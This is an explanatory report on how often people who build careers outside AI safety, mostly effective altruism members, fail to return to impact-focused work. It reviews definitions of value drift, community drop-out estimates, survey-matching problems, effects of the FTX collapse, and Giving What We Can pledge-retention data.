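# Value drift and non-return among people who build careers outside AI safety first

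## What does it mean to drift, to drop out or not to return?

AI safety is research, engineering, policy and support work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some people who want to do this work first take a job in consulting, finance or technology, planning to move to AI safety after a few years of building skills, savings and a reputation. Some of them never move. "Non-return" means that someone doesn't take up impact-focused work (a job they choose mainly for the good they expect it to do) after a period elsewhere that they intended as preparation for it.

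This risk is mostly discussed as "value drift", a change over time in what a person cares about, and in practice a weakening of altruistic aims. Value drift is one possible cause of non-return, but a person can also still be working at a bank at 40 with the same values they had at 22.

There are serious arguments for preparing elsewhere first. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, uses the term "career capital" for the skills, credentials, contacts, reputation and savings that make a person more useful in later work. A chapter of its career guide, 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, compares two years at a nonprofit with two years at the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte followed by a move to the nonprofit. Starting at Deloitte is the better choice only if it leads to a significantly more senior nonprofit job. The guide also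 gives a rough calculation in favour of waiting. If one year of training makes someone 30% more productive for the next four, they produce 5.2 years' worth of work in five years instead of 5. This calculation assumes that the person comes back. The same chapter warns that people who go off to prepare find it easy to drift, and suggests that they keep up conferences, volunteering or small donations in the meantime. An older article, 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, discusses whether someone who could work as an AI safety engineer today should do a PhD first. One of the costs it lists is that they might give up on having an impact along the way.

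Career advice has recently moved towards spending less time in other fields before entering AI safety, because many people now expect AI to change the world within a few years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, that people with no background in AI can get into policy or communications roles in a couple of months. The newer advice doesn't help people who have already spent six years building a career outside AI safety.

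### Why the evidence comes from one community

Most of what we know about such people comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. EA is an imperfect source because many members care mainly about global poverty or farm animals, and people can want to work on AI safety without joining EA. But the overlap is large and growing. The research group Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire for the community. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that the priority respondents give to AI risks has risen steadily since the survey first asked, and that the most engaged members rate those risks higher than the less engaged do. 80,000 Hours has also shifted its strategy towards AI risk, and described the shift as a bet that might fail.

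The more practical reason is that EA members also keep records. Giving What We Can runs the 10% Pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities until retirement. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* counts roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers, who together record more than $80 million in donations a year. By June 2026, *A powerful community of effective givers*, also from Giving What We Can, listed 11,028 people who had taken the 10% Pledge itself. The EA Survey asks people how they try to do good. In 2024, 26% of those who answered said their main approach was building skills to have an impact later. Some of them were students, and some may have been building skills inside the field, but all of them expected to do most of their good later.

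Headcounts don't show how many people have left. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports that engagement with the organisation's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate falls in the previous two years. A community can grow like that even if half of its older members leave, as long as enough new ones join.

### Four versions of one person

Maya is an invented example. In 2026 she is 23, belongs to a local EA group, has taken the 10% Pledge and joins a consulting firm. She tells her friends that she will leave for a job in AI policy by the end of 2030. By 2031 her life could have gone in at least four ways.

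**Her values change.** Maya now thinks she was a bit of a zealot at 23. She cares about her family and her town, and no longer feels much responsibility for strangers or future disasters. She has stopped giving and seeing the group. She could apply for the AI policy job but doesn't want to.

**Her values stay the same and her behaviour changes.** Maya still thinks AI is the most important problem. But the firm moved her to a city with no EA group, she works until nine, and she has a flat that she couldn't afford on a policy salary. Her donations have fallen to 2% of her income. She plans to apply next year, but she had the same plan last year. This is usually called "lifestyle drift", meaning that habits and spending change in ways that make altruistic plans harder to carry out.

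**Maya leaves the community but still does impact-focused work.** In 2029 she moved to a government office that tests AI models. She finds EA events tiresome and has unsubscribed from everything, but she gives 10% as before. The organiser of her old group would count her as lost.

**Maya stays in the community but never changes jobs.** She donates 10% of her income, goes to the yearly conference and answers every survey. Half her friends work on AI safety. She is still at the firm, where she is now a manager.

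| Maya in 2031 | Changed her values | Left the community | Broke the pledge | Never took up the planned career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values changed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Values the same, behaviour changed | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Left EA, works on AI policy | no | yes | no | no |
| Stayed in EA, still at the firm | no | no | no | yes |

Three of the four Mayas are cases of non-return, and three have left the community. A researcher who measured non-return by counting leavers would therefore get the right total, but would wrongly include the civil servant and leave out the manager.

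### The 2018 argument over the term

Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) set off the main argument about what the words mean by trying to count how many people had drifted. Savoie went through people he had met in his first year in EA and noted how involved each still was five years later. He defined value drift as becoming less motivated over time to do altruistic things, and he left out people who had only switched causes. He sorted people by rough levels of dedication, such as giving away half or a tenth of their income. So he tracked behaviour, though he had talked to many of these people about their reasons.

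A commenter objected to the label "value drift". Someone who moves to a new city and then does less for EA may have changed their values, lost motivation, or just have fewer people around to start projects with, and Savoie's data fitted all three explanations. The commenter thought the difference mattered because the community should treat people who share its goals but struggle to act on them very differently from people who no longer share them. After she had a baby, EA members who had known her for years assumed that she no longer cared about having a high impact, while nobody asked the baby's father, who was also in EA, whether he planned to stay at home. She worried that this assumption could become self-fulfilling, because news of openings in EA often travels by word of mouth. If people stop telling a new parent about jobs, she stops getting them, even if her values haven't changed.

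Savoie conceded much of this. He proposed separating "value change", such as coming to care more about one's own compatriots than about people abroad, from "action change". An example of the latter is someone who still believes in vegetarianism but eats meat after moving somewhere that makes it harder to avoid. He said he had used "value drift" for both partly because he expected a change in values to lead eventually to a change in action.

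The commenter replied that it usually happens the other way round, with people ceasing to act on a value before they cease to hold it. She called this a known result in psychology but gave no source, so her reply alone is weak evidence. Her better evidence was a story that Savoie himself had put together from several real cases. In it, a student called Alice joins an EA group, takes the giving pledge and does an internship at an EA organisation. Then she has a hard year of study and lets the group lapse. She starts seeing someone who doesn't share her interest in charity, and gradually stops reading about EA. After her degree she goes into consulting for the career capital. She spends her first pay cheques on moving out, puts the next ones towards six months of savings, and ends up giving away a little over 1% of her income. A composite story can't prove which comes first, but it is hard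 to find a point in this one where Alice's values change before her behaviour does.

Marisa Jurczyk's interviews with eighteen EA members, for an undergraduate thesis, weakly support the same view. Ten mentioned habits like reading EA material or going to a local group, and most of those ten seemed to think the habits helped maintain their values. Three said that being involved made them feel more aligned with the movement. Jurczyk suspected that some of them had picked the idea up from advice posts. If the commenter is right about the order, though, asking a consultant every year whether she still cares about AI safety would catch the problem late.

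In one of those advice posts, *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift*, Darius Meissner (2018) defined value drift as an internal change in a person's value system or motivation, and lifestyle drift as an external change in circumstances that makes the values harder to act on. He added that leaving EA isn't necessarily value drift if the person still puts helping others effectively near the top of their priorities. That covers Maya the civil servant. It doesn't settle the original disagreement, because Meissner counts lost motivation as value drift, while the 2018 commenter counted it as a difficulty in acting. If Maya still agreed with everything she believed at 23 but was too worn out to fill in an application, she would have drifted by Meissner's definition but not by the commenter's.

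Family life also makes drift harder to define. Another commenter under Savoie's post guessed that someone who cut their giving from half to a tenth of their income after having children would say that EA still mattered to them, but their children mattered more. Jurczyk calls this "hierarchical" drift, in which a person's values change order but none disappears. The parent may not regret the change, even if it would have dismayed their younger self.

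### Is the whole idea too narrow?

A later post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, criticized the community's use of "value drift" more broadly. Its author complained that EA members use the phrase only when someone becomes less of an effective altruist, and never when someone becomes more altruistic, although that is also a change of values. The author also thought they confuse losing the values with quitting the community. A person can stop donating because they took a pay cut to do useful work directly, or because they had always planned to give most of their money early. The author wanted people who study member retention to use that term instead.

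The broader sense appears in written definitions. The EA Forum's topic page *Value drift* covers any change in a person's or community's values, including changes for the better. LessWrong's *Value drift* applies the term to AI systems as well as people. One commenter on the critical post guessed that EA had borrowed the phrase from AI alignment, where it describes something alien and alarming, and applied it to what most people would call changing priorities.

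Toon Alfrink's *Against value drift* attributes most departures to a change in incentives. The comments on it show how hard that claim is to test. One reader wrote that living in the San Francisco Bay Area had slowly dulled their anger at extreme inequality, without any new argument having persuaded them. Another answered that the reader's values probably hadn't changed, since otherwise the reader wouldn't be worried about the change. The first reader replied with a question that a survey can't answer, asking whether someone who feels that they value distant strangers, but has stopped sending them money, still values them as much as before.

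### What "drop-out" counts

In 2020 Todd used the more neutral term "drop-out rate" so that he could compare the existing estimates without first settling what value drift is or judging whether people had left for good reasons. He counted people as drop-outs if they had stopped both engaging with the EA community and working on paths that the community commonly considers high-impact. Where he could, he looked separately at people who had only become less involved.

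Someone counts as a drop-out only if both conditions hold. Maya is a drop-out both in the version where her values changed and in the version with the expensive flat. The civil servant isn't, because she works on something the community rates highly. The manager isn't either. She keeps the 10% Pledge, and for one of his samples Todd counted people as still involved if they did anything as engaged as that.

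Among people who all planned to return by a certain date, the non-return rate after that date is therefore at least as high as the drop-out rate. Everyone who has dropped out by then has also not returned, but some who haven't returned will still be going to conferences. Todd's figures can't show how many such people there are, because he wasn't looking for them.

### What a study of non-return would need

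No existing source has all three things a proper study needs: a plan the person stated at the start, a date by which they meant to carry it out, and a follow-up after that date that reaches them whether or not they are still involved.

Savoie followed up after five years but had no record of what career each person had planned. One commenter on his post was giving about $30,000 a year and spending about 20 hours a week on EA projects, but felt he had fallen short because as a student he had expected to give $100,000 a year or work on EA full time. Another reader thought he looked extremely involved. Nobody can say which of them was right without a written record of what he planned as a student.

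Giving What We Can has a dated promise and yearly donation records, but the promise is about money, so a consultant can keep it without ever changing jobs. The EA Survey includes questions about career strategy, and some people's answers can be linked from one round to the next, but it sets no date for the move and can't track anyone who stops filling it in. Meissner pointed out that the people whose values have drifted most are the least likely to take part, which is non-response bias. 80,000 Hours has followed people who made large changes of career plan, but when Todd reported on them, they had been on its list for only about two years on average, and they were unusually committed from the start.

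Interviews have the same problem. Jurczyk asked her participants to refer her to people who had withdrawn from EA or left it. Two of the people they suggested agreed to talk, but both were still substantially involved, and none of her eighteen participants had left the movement.

Todd sketched a better design: choose the sample in advance, record whatever might predict who leaves, and try hard to reach everyone five years later. Researchers studying non-return would have to recruit people as they start the outside job, including people with no tie to EA, and record what move they intend to make and when. They would also want a comparison group of similar people who went straight into AI safety, to separate the effects of the consulting job from differences that existed before anyone took it. And they would have to ask about values, community, giving and work separately, or they would again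 fail to distinguish the four Mayas.

The problem is that a group recruited now would not produce its first five-year results until the end of 2031. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whose forecast Todd cited to Qureshi, gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028.

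## How many people leave the effective altruism community?

The closest available measure to a non-return rate is a count of people who have left EA. These counts range from nobody leaving in six years to nearly two-thirds of a group leaving in five years. They differ mostly because they cover different groups and use different definitions of leaving. Almost all predate November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and EA lost one of its biggest funders.

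### Counting acquaintances

The best-known count is Joey Savoie's five-year follow-up of his acquaintances. He had worked for four EA organisations and lived in four countries, so they didn't all come from one place. He included 38 people who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had acted on it (for example by taking the giving pledge or running a local group), and whose later paths he knew. He put 16 in a "50%" group and 22 in a "10%" group. The labels refer to dedication in general, so a person who worked long hours for an EA organisation and built their life around it belonged in the 50% group whatever they donated.

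Five years on, 9 of the 16 were still at around 50%, and 8 of the 22 were still at around 10%. Nobody had moved up. Because the groups are so small, the 95% intervals (roughly the range of true rates that fit the count) are wide. The interval for the share who kept their level runs from about 33% to 77% for the more dedicated people, and from about 20% to 57% for the others. These ranges overlap too much for the sample to really show that dedicated people last longer, although Savoie thought it did. He also wrote that about 30% of the more dedicated people had drifted, against about 60% of the rest, but his counts give 44% and 64%, a gap of 20 percentage points rather than 30.

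Even 44% is too high an estimate of how many people left. When someone asked Savoie where the drifters from the 50% group had ended up, he took a quick look and guessed that about three-quarters of them, or about five of the seven, had moved to the 10% group. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, concluded that only about 2 of the 16 had dropped out completely. Savoie's data don't allow the same correction for the 10% group, because he had no lower category to separate people who went from 10% to 5% from people who left entirely.

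Savoie suspected that his figures were too low, because he tends to befriend dedicated people and lose touch with people who leave. That seems right, since counting only the people whose later lives you know about misses some of those who left.

### Matching survey answers across years

The EA Survey reaches far more people than Savoie knew personally. In *EA Survey 2018*, Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford) used it to estimate a retention rate, the share of a starting group still involved after a stated time. One method gave about 16% and the other about 60%.

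Wildeford got the 16% by checking how many email addresses from one survey reappeared in later years. Respondents can leave an address, which the survey team stores in encrypted form. Of the people who took the 2015 survey, identified with EA and gave an address, 16% reappeared in 2017 and 15% in 2018. Of those who gave an address in 2017, 27% reappeared in 2018.

Wildeford summarized his email data as showing about 16% retention after four to five years, but none of the comparisons in the data cover that long a period. The 16% comes from a two-year comparison, and a three-year comparison gave 15%. Taken literally, the 16% figure would mean that EA lost about five-sixths of its members in two years.

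However, most of the missing people seem to have changed email address, left the email box blank or skipped a survey, rather than leaving the community. If 73% of people really left every year, about 2% would remain after three years, but Wildeford found 15%. The 2015 group also barely shrank between 2017 and 2018. People are still hard to track in more recent surveys. More than three-quarters of the trackable people who answered in 2022 couldn't be found among the 2024 respondents.

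A later check shows that matching people across records can be badly misleading. In *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics*, Ben West (2021) tried to measure how many highly engaged people were staying involved with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and the EA Forum. He took 129 people who had said, when applying to an online conference in 2020, that they worked for an EA organisation. An automated search for them in records of CEA's 2021 events and courses, Forum reading and donations, and in the 2020 EA Survey, found 70%.

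West looked up the other 39 by hand:

- 16 still had the same job.
- 8 were people he personally knew to be still involved.
- 5 had moved to another job that he considered EA work.
- 3 had only ever been volunteers or similar.
- 1 he couldn't find.
- 6 seemed to have really left.

The automatic search no longer found 39 people, but only six of them had clearly left the community, which is 4.7% of the 129 in about a year. Even this count depends on West's judgement of which new jobs were EA jobs. Maya, who left the community to test AI models for a government, could have been counted either way.

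Wildeford's 60% comes from comparing cohorts, and he trusts it more than the email figure. Anyone who took the 2014 survey must have joined EA by then, so he compared the number of people who took it with the number in the 2018 survey who said they had joined by 2014. Todd gives these numbers as about 1,500 and 885, which makes 59% retention over four years.

This method doesn't track individuals. Someone who joined in 2013, skipped the 2014 survey and answered in 2018 is counted in place of someone who left, which raises the retention rate. Someone who is still involved but has tired of filling in surveys lowers it. Wildeford worried mainly about the first error, but a reader argued that the second should roughly cancel or even outweigh it.

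The size of the starting group is also uncertain. In 2014, 2,408 people took the survey, 1,146 gave enough answers to be usable, and 813 of those considered themselves part of the movement. Todd's 1,500 matches none of these totals. Dividing 885 by each total gives retention rates of 37%, 77% and 109%. Retention can't exceed 100%, so if the starting group is the 813, the 885 must include people from outside it, who offset some of those who left.

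The cohort method's result also depends on survey turnout. In 2018, 2,651 people answered the survey's gender question, but only 1,621 did in 2020. If turnout in 2018 had been as low as in 2020, and early joiners had skipped the survey at the same rate as everyone else, the method would have given about 36%, even with no one else leaving EA. The 60% figure is better than the email figure, but it's still very rough.

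### Going down a list of names

A more reliable way is to take an old list of names and find out what happened to everyone on it. An anonymous commenter on Savoie's post used public information to do this for the 17 people on CEA's team in 2011. The commenter concluded that about 75% were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. Todd later cited this as showing that perhaps four people, or 24%, had dropped out.

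But the commenter had marked four people as "unknown", and one of them was working at CEA again by January 2022. A former teammate said that another member, whom the commenter had listed in an EA job, no longer really identified with EA by 2020. With 17 people, one such correction changes the rate by six percentage points. In 2020, nine years after the starting date, Todd counted three drop-outs and two people who had become less involved.

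One reader thought CEA's founders were the best possible case, so losing a quarter of them was more alarming than losing half of the ordinary members. Michelle Hutchinson, one of the 17, replied that they had all been students and volunteers at the time. To be on the list, people had to have volunteered about five hours a week for about a year.

Todd also found the list of 69 attendees from a weekend retreat that CEA held in 2014. They included founders of the movement and people who had only just heard of it. In 2020, several of his colleagues went through the list using what they knew about each person, and checked 80,000 Hours' engagement records when they weren't sure. About 10 of the 69 had dropped out in six years.

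Ordinary attendees left much more often than staff or speakers. None of the 14 people listed as staff had clearly left, and only one of the 24 speakers had. Todd calculated that 20% of the attendees who weren't speakers had left, but that group includes most of the staff. Without the staff, the rate is about 29%, or slightly lower because a few people were both staff and speakers.

The staff and speaker figures don't apply to someone who is about to join a bank. By 2020, 12 of the 14 staff and 20 of the 24 speakers worked at EA organisations, and working at one makes it hard to drift away from the community.

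| Group | Left or cut back | Period | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's more dedicated contacts | 7 of 16 cut back | 5 years | 23–67% |
| Savoie's less dedicated contacts | 14 of 22 cut back | 5 years | 43–80% |
| CEA's 2011 team | 3 of 17 left | 9 years | 6–41% |
| Everyone at the 2014 retreat | about 10 of 69 left | 6 years | 8–25% |
| Speakers at the retreat | 1 of 24 left | 6 years | 1–20% |
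| Staff at the retreat | 0 of 14 left | 6 years | 0–22% |
| West's employees of EA organisations | 6 of 129 left | about 1 year | 2–10% |

The intervals account only for chance. They assume that each group is a random sample of some larger population, and none of these groups is. They also can't correct for any bias from having friends and colleagues decide who still counted as involved.

### Todd's estimates

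Todd combined these samples with pledge records, which the next section covers, and with the 80,000 Hours follow-up of about 27 people who had changed their career plans. None of the 27 had dropped out after about two years, but people don't often leave straight after changing jobs. He then gave four estimates for the next five years:

| Where someone starts | Likely to become less involved within five years |
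|---|---|
| Highly engaged and enthusiastic, with strong social ties to EA (about 500 people) | 10% |
| Among the 2,000 or so most engaged members | 20% |
| Keen on EA, but without many friends or colleagues in it | 30% |
| Has taken the giving pledge but is otherwise not very involved | 40% |

Todd said these figures weren't especially robust. His post mostly discusses drop-out, but the four estimates are for people becoming less involved, so the rates for leaving completely should be lower. The estimates also assume that EA continues in something like its current form, so they don't include the risk that the whole movement collapses.

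Todd thinks the biggest influence on whether people stay is social integration, meaning how many of their friends and colleagues belong to the community. In a comment on Savoie's post, he said he would expect an employee of an EA organisation to stay longer than someone who says they'll give away half their income but has no good friends in EA.

If Todd is right, a consulting job is riskier than the 10% figure suggests, because it replaces EA colleagues with colleagues outside EA. Maya might start in the top row of the table and be in the third row two years later. But none of these samples can show that the job would cause this, because people who take jobs at EA organisations may have been more attached to the movement to begin with.

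Matt Lerner, a reader of Todd's post, combined the samples using a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true rate to differ between studies. He got an average five-year drop-out rate of about 23%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 41%. Todd objected that the groups were too different to combine. Lerner replied that the method is designed for that situation, but agreed that 23% wasn't the true rate for anyone in particular. When he added engagement to the model, the rate was 21 percentage points lower for highly engaged people. A slightly different model gave rates of 7% for highly engaged people and 38% for everyone else, a gap of 31 points. Such a large change between similar models is a sign that there isn't much data behind the estimates.

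West's one-year figure is close to Todd's estimate but too uncertain to be strong support for it. A 20% loss over five years is equivalent to 4.4% a year if the rate is constant, and West found 4.7%, which he called almost identical. His interval of 2–10% a year, however, implies a loss of between 10% and 40% over five years. West calculated that CEA would need a sample of 185 people, more than he had checked, to detect a doubling of the yearly loss from 5% to 10%. He said CEA was therefore considering other measures and leaning towards ones based on people who use its services.

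### Why the yearly rate might fall

Todd expected people to leave at a lower rate over time. He guessed that the loss in years five to ten would be 50–75% of the loss in the first five years, and lower still after ten years. In his samples, departures seemed slightly more common in the early years, but he had no data beyond ten years.

The rate of leaving may fall over time because people become more attached as they make friends and build a reputation. It may also fall through sorting, where the less attached people leave first. Suppose half of a group has a 2% chance of leaving each year and the other half has a 20% chance. In the first year, 11% of the group leaves. In the sixth year, only about 7% of those remaining leave, although no individual has become less likely to leave. Todd expected the rate to fall even among equally engaged people, so he thought sorting was only part of the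 explanation. The samples are too small to separate the two effects. If it's mostly sorting, a consultant who has stayed for five years has evidence that she was less likely to leave from the start, but staying hasn't reduced her chance of leaving.

The question matters a lot over a whole career. Todd gave an example in which a very engaged group loses 10% of its original members in the first five years, another 7% by year ten and another 15% by year thirty. That leaves 68%. A commenter called Larks then calculated how long the average member would stay involved in a 40-year career, assuming that people leave halfway through each period:

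0.10 × 2.5 + 0.07 × 7.5 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.68 × 40 ≈ 31 years

Todd originally wrote 20 years, but changed it to about 30 after this comment. He had previously assumed that a typical member would stay involved for less than half of their career. After the change, he thought that much of the impact of the most engaged people would come from work they do 15 or more years later. This is encouraging for people who want to spend time preparing, but it depends on a guess about how many people leave between years ten and thirty.

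Todd was most unsure how many people would leave in middle age. Most members were under 35 in 2020, so few had yet bought a house or had children. He hadn't seen parents around him leaving in large numbers, but he knew that people tend to become less active in social movements as they get older. The median age of EA Survey respondents was 25 in 2014 and 31 in 2024, so many members are only now reaching the age he was unsure about.

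### After FTX

Todd also warned that his figures might be too low because EA hadn't yet been through a major scandal, and people might leave in large numbers when one came. In January 2022 he wrote that these were still the best data he knew of. FTX went bankrupt that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's best-known supporters, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

In a survey of the community a few weeks after the collapse, 38% of respondents said that the crisis had made them less likely to associate with EA. In a smaller follow-up a year later, with 398 respondents, 39% were less engaged than the year before and 29% were more engaged. The most common change, reported by 31%, was to keep promoting EA projects or ideas but stop calling them "EA". Far fewer had stopped using online EA spaces (about 7%), going to events (5.5%) or working on any EA projects (4.3%).

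Non-response bias must make those last percentages underestimate how many people leave. Counting only self-described effective altruists could overestimate it, because the count would miss the 31%, as it would miss Maya the civil servant.

Public measures of activity also declined after the collapse. The EA newsletter had been gaining nearly 300 subscribers a month, then lost about 150 a month for roughly nine months. Corrected data later showed that the total was roughly flat from mid-2023. A subscriber count can fall because fewer people sign up or because more people unsubscribe, so it doesn't measure how many members left.

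The 2024 EA Survey had about 40% fewer respondents than the 2022 one, but data on the people who could be tracked between the two don't support one reader's inference that many left-wing members had quit over the scandals. About 77% of the left-wing respondents from 2022 were missing in 2024, compared with 74% of centrists and 73% of those on the centre-left. The few respondents on the right were, if anything, more likely to be missing. Turnout had also fallen by nearly 40% between 2018 and 2020, without any comparable scandal, and then doubled by 2022.

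The most recent figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which sorts people into tiers by how deeply they engage with its programmes. Every tier grew in 2025 as engagement recovered. The number of people taking a first look at EA rose from about 47,000 to 58,000. The number starting to take substantial action, measured mostly by attendance at EA Global conferences, rose from about 3,900 to 4,900. The number of people who logged in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%.

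These are headcounts, so they can rise even as people leave. The 4,900 in 2025 could be all 3,900 from 2024 plus 1,000 newcomers, or 1,900 of them plus 3,000 newcomers. CEA points out that someone can skip a year of EA Global and still be highly engaged. It also counts recent participants who have gone on to jobs it considers high-impact, a group that grew by about 20% to roughly 2,700 people. That count is more relevant here, but it doesn't show how many people planned to take such a job and never did. CEA's progress report *Building sustainable momentum* also uses headcounts for its 2026 goal, which is growth of at least 10–15% in each tier.

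### Asking the people who stayed

The 2024 EA Survey asked people how likely they were to still be involved in the community in three years, assuming it still existed in roughly its current form. 85.9% thought they probably would be, 9.4% put the odds at about even, and 4.7% thought it unlikely.

The survey covers only people who were still in EA, so its results don't show a drop-out rate of about 5% over three years, or 14% counting the undecided. Suppose that 1,000 people belonged to EA in 2021. Whether 100 or 500 of them had left by 2024, a survey of those remaining might find that 86% expected to stay.

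In the 2022 survey, which was partly carried out before FTX collapsed, 84.1% of respondents expected to stay. The share was slightly higher in 2024, despite the worst scandal in the movement's history. Perhaps the scandal changed few people's plans, but the share could also have risen because many of the doubtful people had left before the 2024 survey.

The same problem affects questions about what keeps people involved. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, respondents rated how things like personal contacts, local groups and podcasts had affected their chances of staying over the past year. Fewer than 15% of those who had come into significant contact with a given factor said it had made them less likely to stay. Rethink Priorities warned that people who were strongly put off by something might have left before they could answer.

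In 2024, the longest-standing members were the least satisfied with the community. People who had joined before 2010 rated it 6.25 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.55 among those who had joined that year. If the only effect were that unhappy people left and happy ones remained, long-standing members should be the most satisfied. Some people evidently stay for a long time without liking the community much.

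People's forecasts about themselves are also weak evidence. Most of the people Savoie talked to about value drift had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic in the long term, and more than half of his sample had cut back within five years. The three years that people were asked about in 2022 ended in late 2025, so their predictions can now be checked, though this would mean tracking down those who no longer fill in the survey.

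## How many people keep a long-term giving pledge?

Giving What We Can's records avoid one problem with the EA Survey because everyone in them took the 10% Pledge on a known date, and the organisation still has contact details for those who lose touch. The records' weakness is that Giving What We Can encourages pledgers to record their gifts on its website but doesn't require it, so someone who records nothing may still be keeping the pledge.

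### The early estimate and the first check on it

In 2015, Giving What We Can estimated that it was losing about 5% of its members a year. The calculation sheet for its fundraising prospectus that year, which uses data from 2009 to 2014, adds 1.7% who left each year to 3.1% who went silent and stopped giving, for a total of 4.8%. Wildeford (2019), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, cites slightly higher figures, with 4.7% going silent each year, meaning that they hadn't replied after two years of roughly annual check-ins, and 5.8% ceasing to report donations. The gap between 4.7% and 3.1% suggests that the organisation expected about a third of its silent members to still be giving.

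If the pledge lost 4.8% of its members each year, 78% would remain after five years and 14% after forty years, the sheet's figure for a typical member's remaining working life. Members had pledged $344 million, but even this optimistic estimate reduced that to $122 million after allowing for people who left or went silent.

Wildeford compared the estimate with the incomes and donations people reported in the EA Survey. Among pledgers who weren't students and earned more than $10,000, 62% gave at least a tenth of their income in 2015, 54% in 2016 and 52% in 2017. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.8%, because someone can miss a year and then resume. Some people also give two years' donations at once to save tax, and British donors may plan around a tax year that starts in April. When Wildeford averaged each person's giving over 2015 and 2016, 69% had given at least a tenth,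 though some of them may not yet have taken the pledge in 2015. One commenter considered these problems and guessed that 73% of the pledgers in the survey were complying, with a 90% interval from 45% to 88%.

Timing can't explain all of the shortfall. About 22% of those who had joined before 2017 gave no more than 5% of their income that year, and few people gave around 20%, the amount expected from someone combining two years' donations. Wildeford also looked up 59 people who had fallen short and found 48 of them on the membership roster, so not many had misremembered taking the pledge.

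Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, was more worried about people who had taken the pledge and then drifted away from EA, since most of them wouldn't have answered the survey. He expected the true share of pledgers keeping the pledge to be much lower. He suggested picking 25 pledgers at random and pursuing them with handwritten letters, phone calls or help from a friend. Giving What We Can later tried something similar, but only after it had a more encouraging result.

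### How average giving held steady while people stopped recording

For their 2020–2022 evaluation, the organisation's researchers calculated the average recorded gift per pledger, counting people who recorded nothing as having given nothing. They expected it to fall as the pledges got older. Instead it stayed level or rose slightly, even though fewer and fewer people were recording gifts. Both can happen at once because the average has two parts:

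average gift per pledger = share who record a gift × average gift among those who do

Suppose that 100 people take the pledge. In the first year, 60 of them record donations of $5,000 each, and five years later, 30 of them record $10,000 each. Charities receive $300,000 in both years, so the average per pledger is still $3,000, although half as many people record a donation. The fall from 60 donors to 30 is a better guide than the average to how likely a person is to stick to a plan.

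A reader charted the evaluation's figures by the year people joined and found that those who had pledged from about 2015 onwards stopped recording donations faster than earlier members. The decline was steep at first, then slowed to between 2% and 6% a year without clearly stopping.

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, separated how many pledgers keep giving from how much they give, and reached the less encouraging conclusion that average giving falls over time. Gifts rose most clearly among people who had pledged between 2009 and 2012, but Whitfield left this group out as unrepresentative. They may have been unusually committed, since early members had to post a paper form to join. Among people who pledged between 2020 and 2023, those who recorded gifts gave about $8,500 a year, and that figure hardly changed with time, so it didn't make up for the people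 who stopped giving.

### The 2025 model

Whitfield pooled people who had pledged from 2013 to 2023 and fitted this curve:

P(t) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52^t

Here t is the number of years since someone took the pledge, with t = 0 for the first year, and P(t) is the share of pledgers who record any gift in that year. That share starts at 59.4% and is supposed to fall towards a floor of 27.8%. The gap between the share and the floor starts at 31.6 percentage points and shrinks by 48% each year, so it is multiplied by 0.52.

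| Years since pledging | Part above the floor | Share recording a gift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 points | 59% |
| 1 | 16.4 points | 44% |
| 2 | 8.5 points | 36% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 29% |

Nearly three-quarters of the whole decline comes in the first two years. Four in ten people record nothing even in their first year.

The 29% is the share of people who recorded a gift in year five. It includes people who recorded nothing in year two and later started again, so it doesn't show how many kept the pledge for five years running. A gift of any size counts, so the curve also doesn't show how many people give the full 10%.

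The floor matters most to the result and is the hardest part to check, because the data cover only the first ten years after a pledge. Whitfield assumes a 35-year giving period, from about age 30 to 65. Over that period, the curve gives an average of 10.4 years of recorded giving per pledger, or about $88,000. The floor accounts for 9.7 of those 10.4 years. If the floor fell by 2% a year, the average would be 7.7 years, and at 5% a year it would be 5.3.

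The floor may also include gifts that were never made. Pledgers can enter a recurring donation on their dashboard, and until recently the system counted it every year unless they cancelled the entry. Someone who stopped the bank transfer but forgot to cancel the entry would still be recorded as a donor. Whitfield's preliminary analysis suggests that correcting for this could lower recorded lifetime giving by 20% or more.

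### Are the people who don't record still giving?

The curve could also be too pessimistic if many people give without recording it. In a comment on Giving What We Can's forum post about the evaluation, Vasco Grilo wrote that about 35% of pledgers, including people on short trial pledges, had never reported a donation by February 2023. Leaving out recent joiners barely changed the figure. He thought the organisation's website made its active community look larger than it was. Whitfield replied that many of Giving What We Can's most engaged pledgers don't record their gifts, and that the organisation had no reliable estimate of how many people fulfil the pledge.

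The organisation had tried to find out by surveying 825 pledgers, 475 of whom had no recorded gifts for 2023. Only 48 of those 475 (about 10%) replied. Twenty confirmed they had given nothing to highly effective charities that year, and the other 28 said they had given.

At face value, this would mean that most non-recorders are donors. Whitfield calculated that they would have given almost $25 million in 2023 without recording it, and found this implausible. The figure seems too high, because it assumes everyone gave roughly as much as the average donor. Averaging in the 20 people who gave nothing lowers it to about $15 million. That is still large compared with the roughly $24 million in recorded gifts from all the pledgers this survey was meant to represent.

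The researchers suspected that people who had given were more willing to answer, so they followed up with 50 of the non-recorders who hadn't replied, emailing all of them and also contacting 25 on LinkedIn. Six people reported their 2023 donations to highly effective charities, and all six reported zero.

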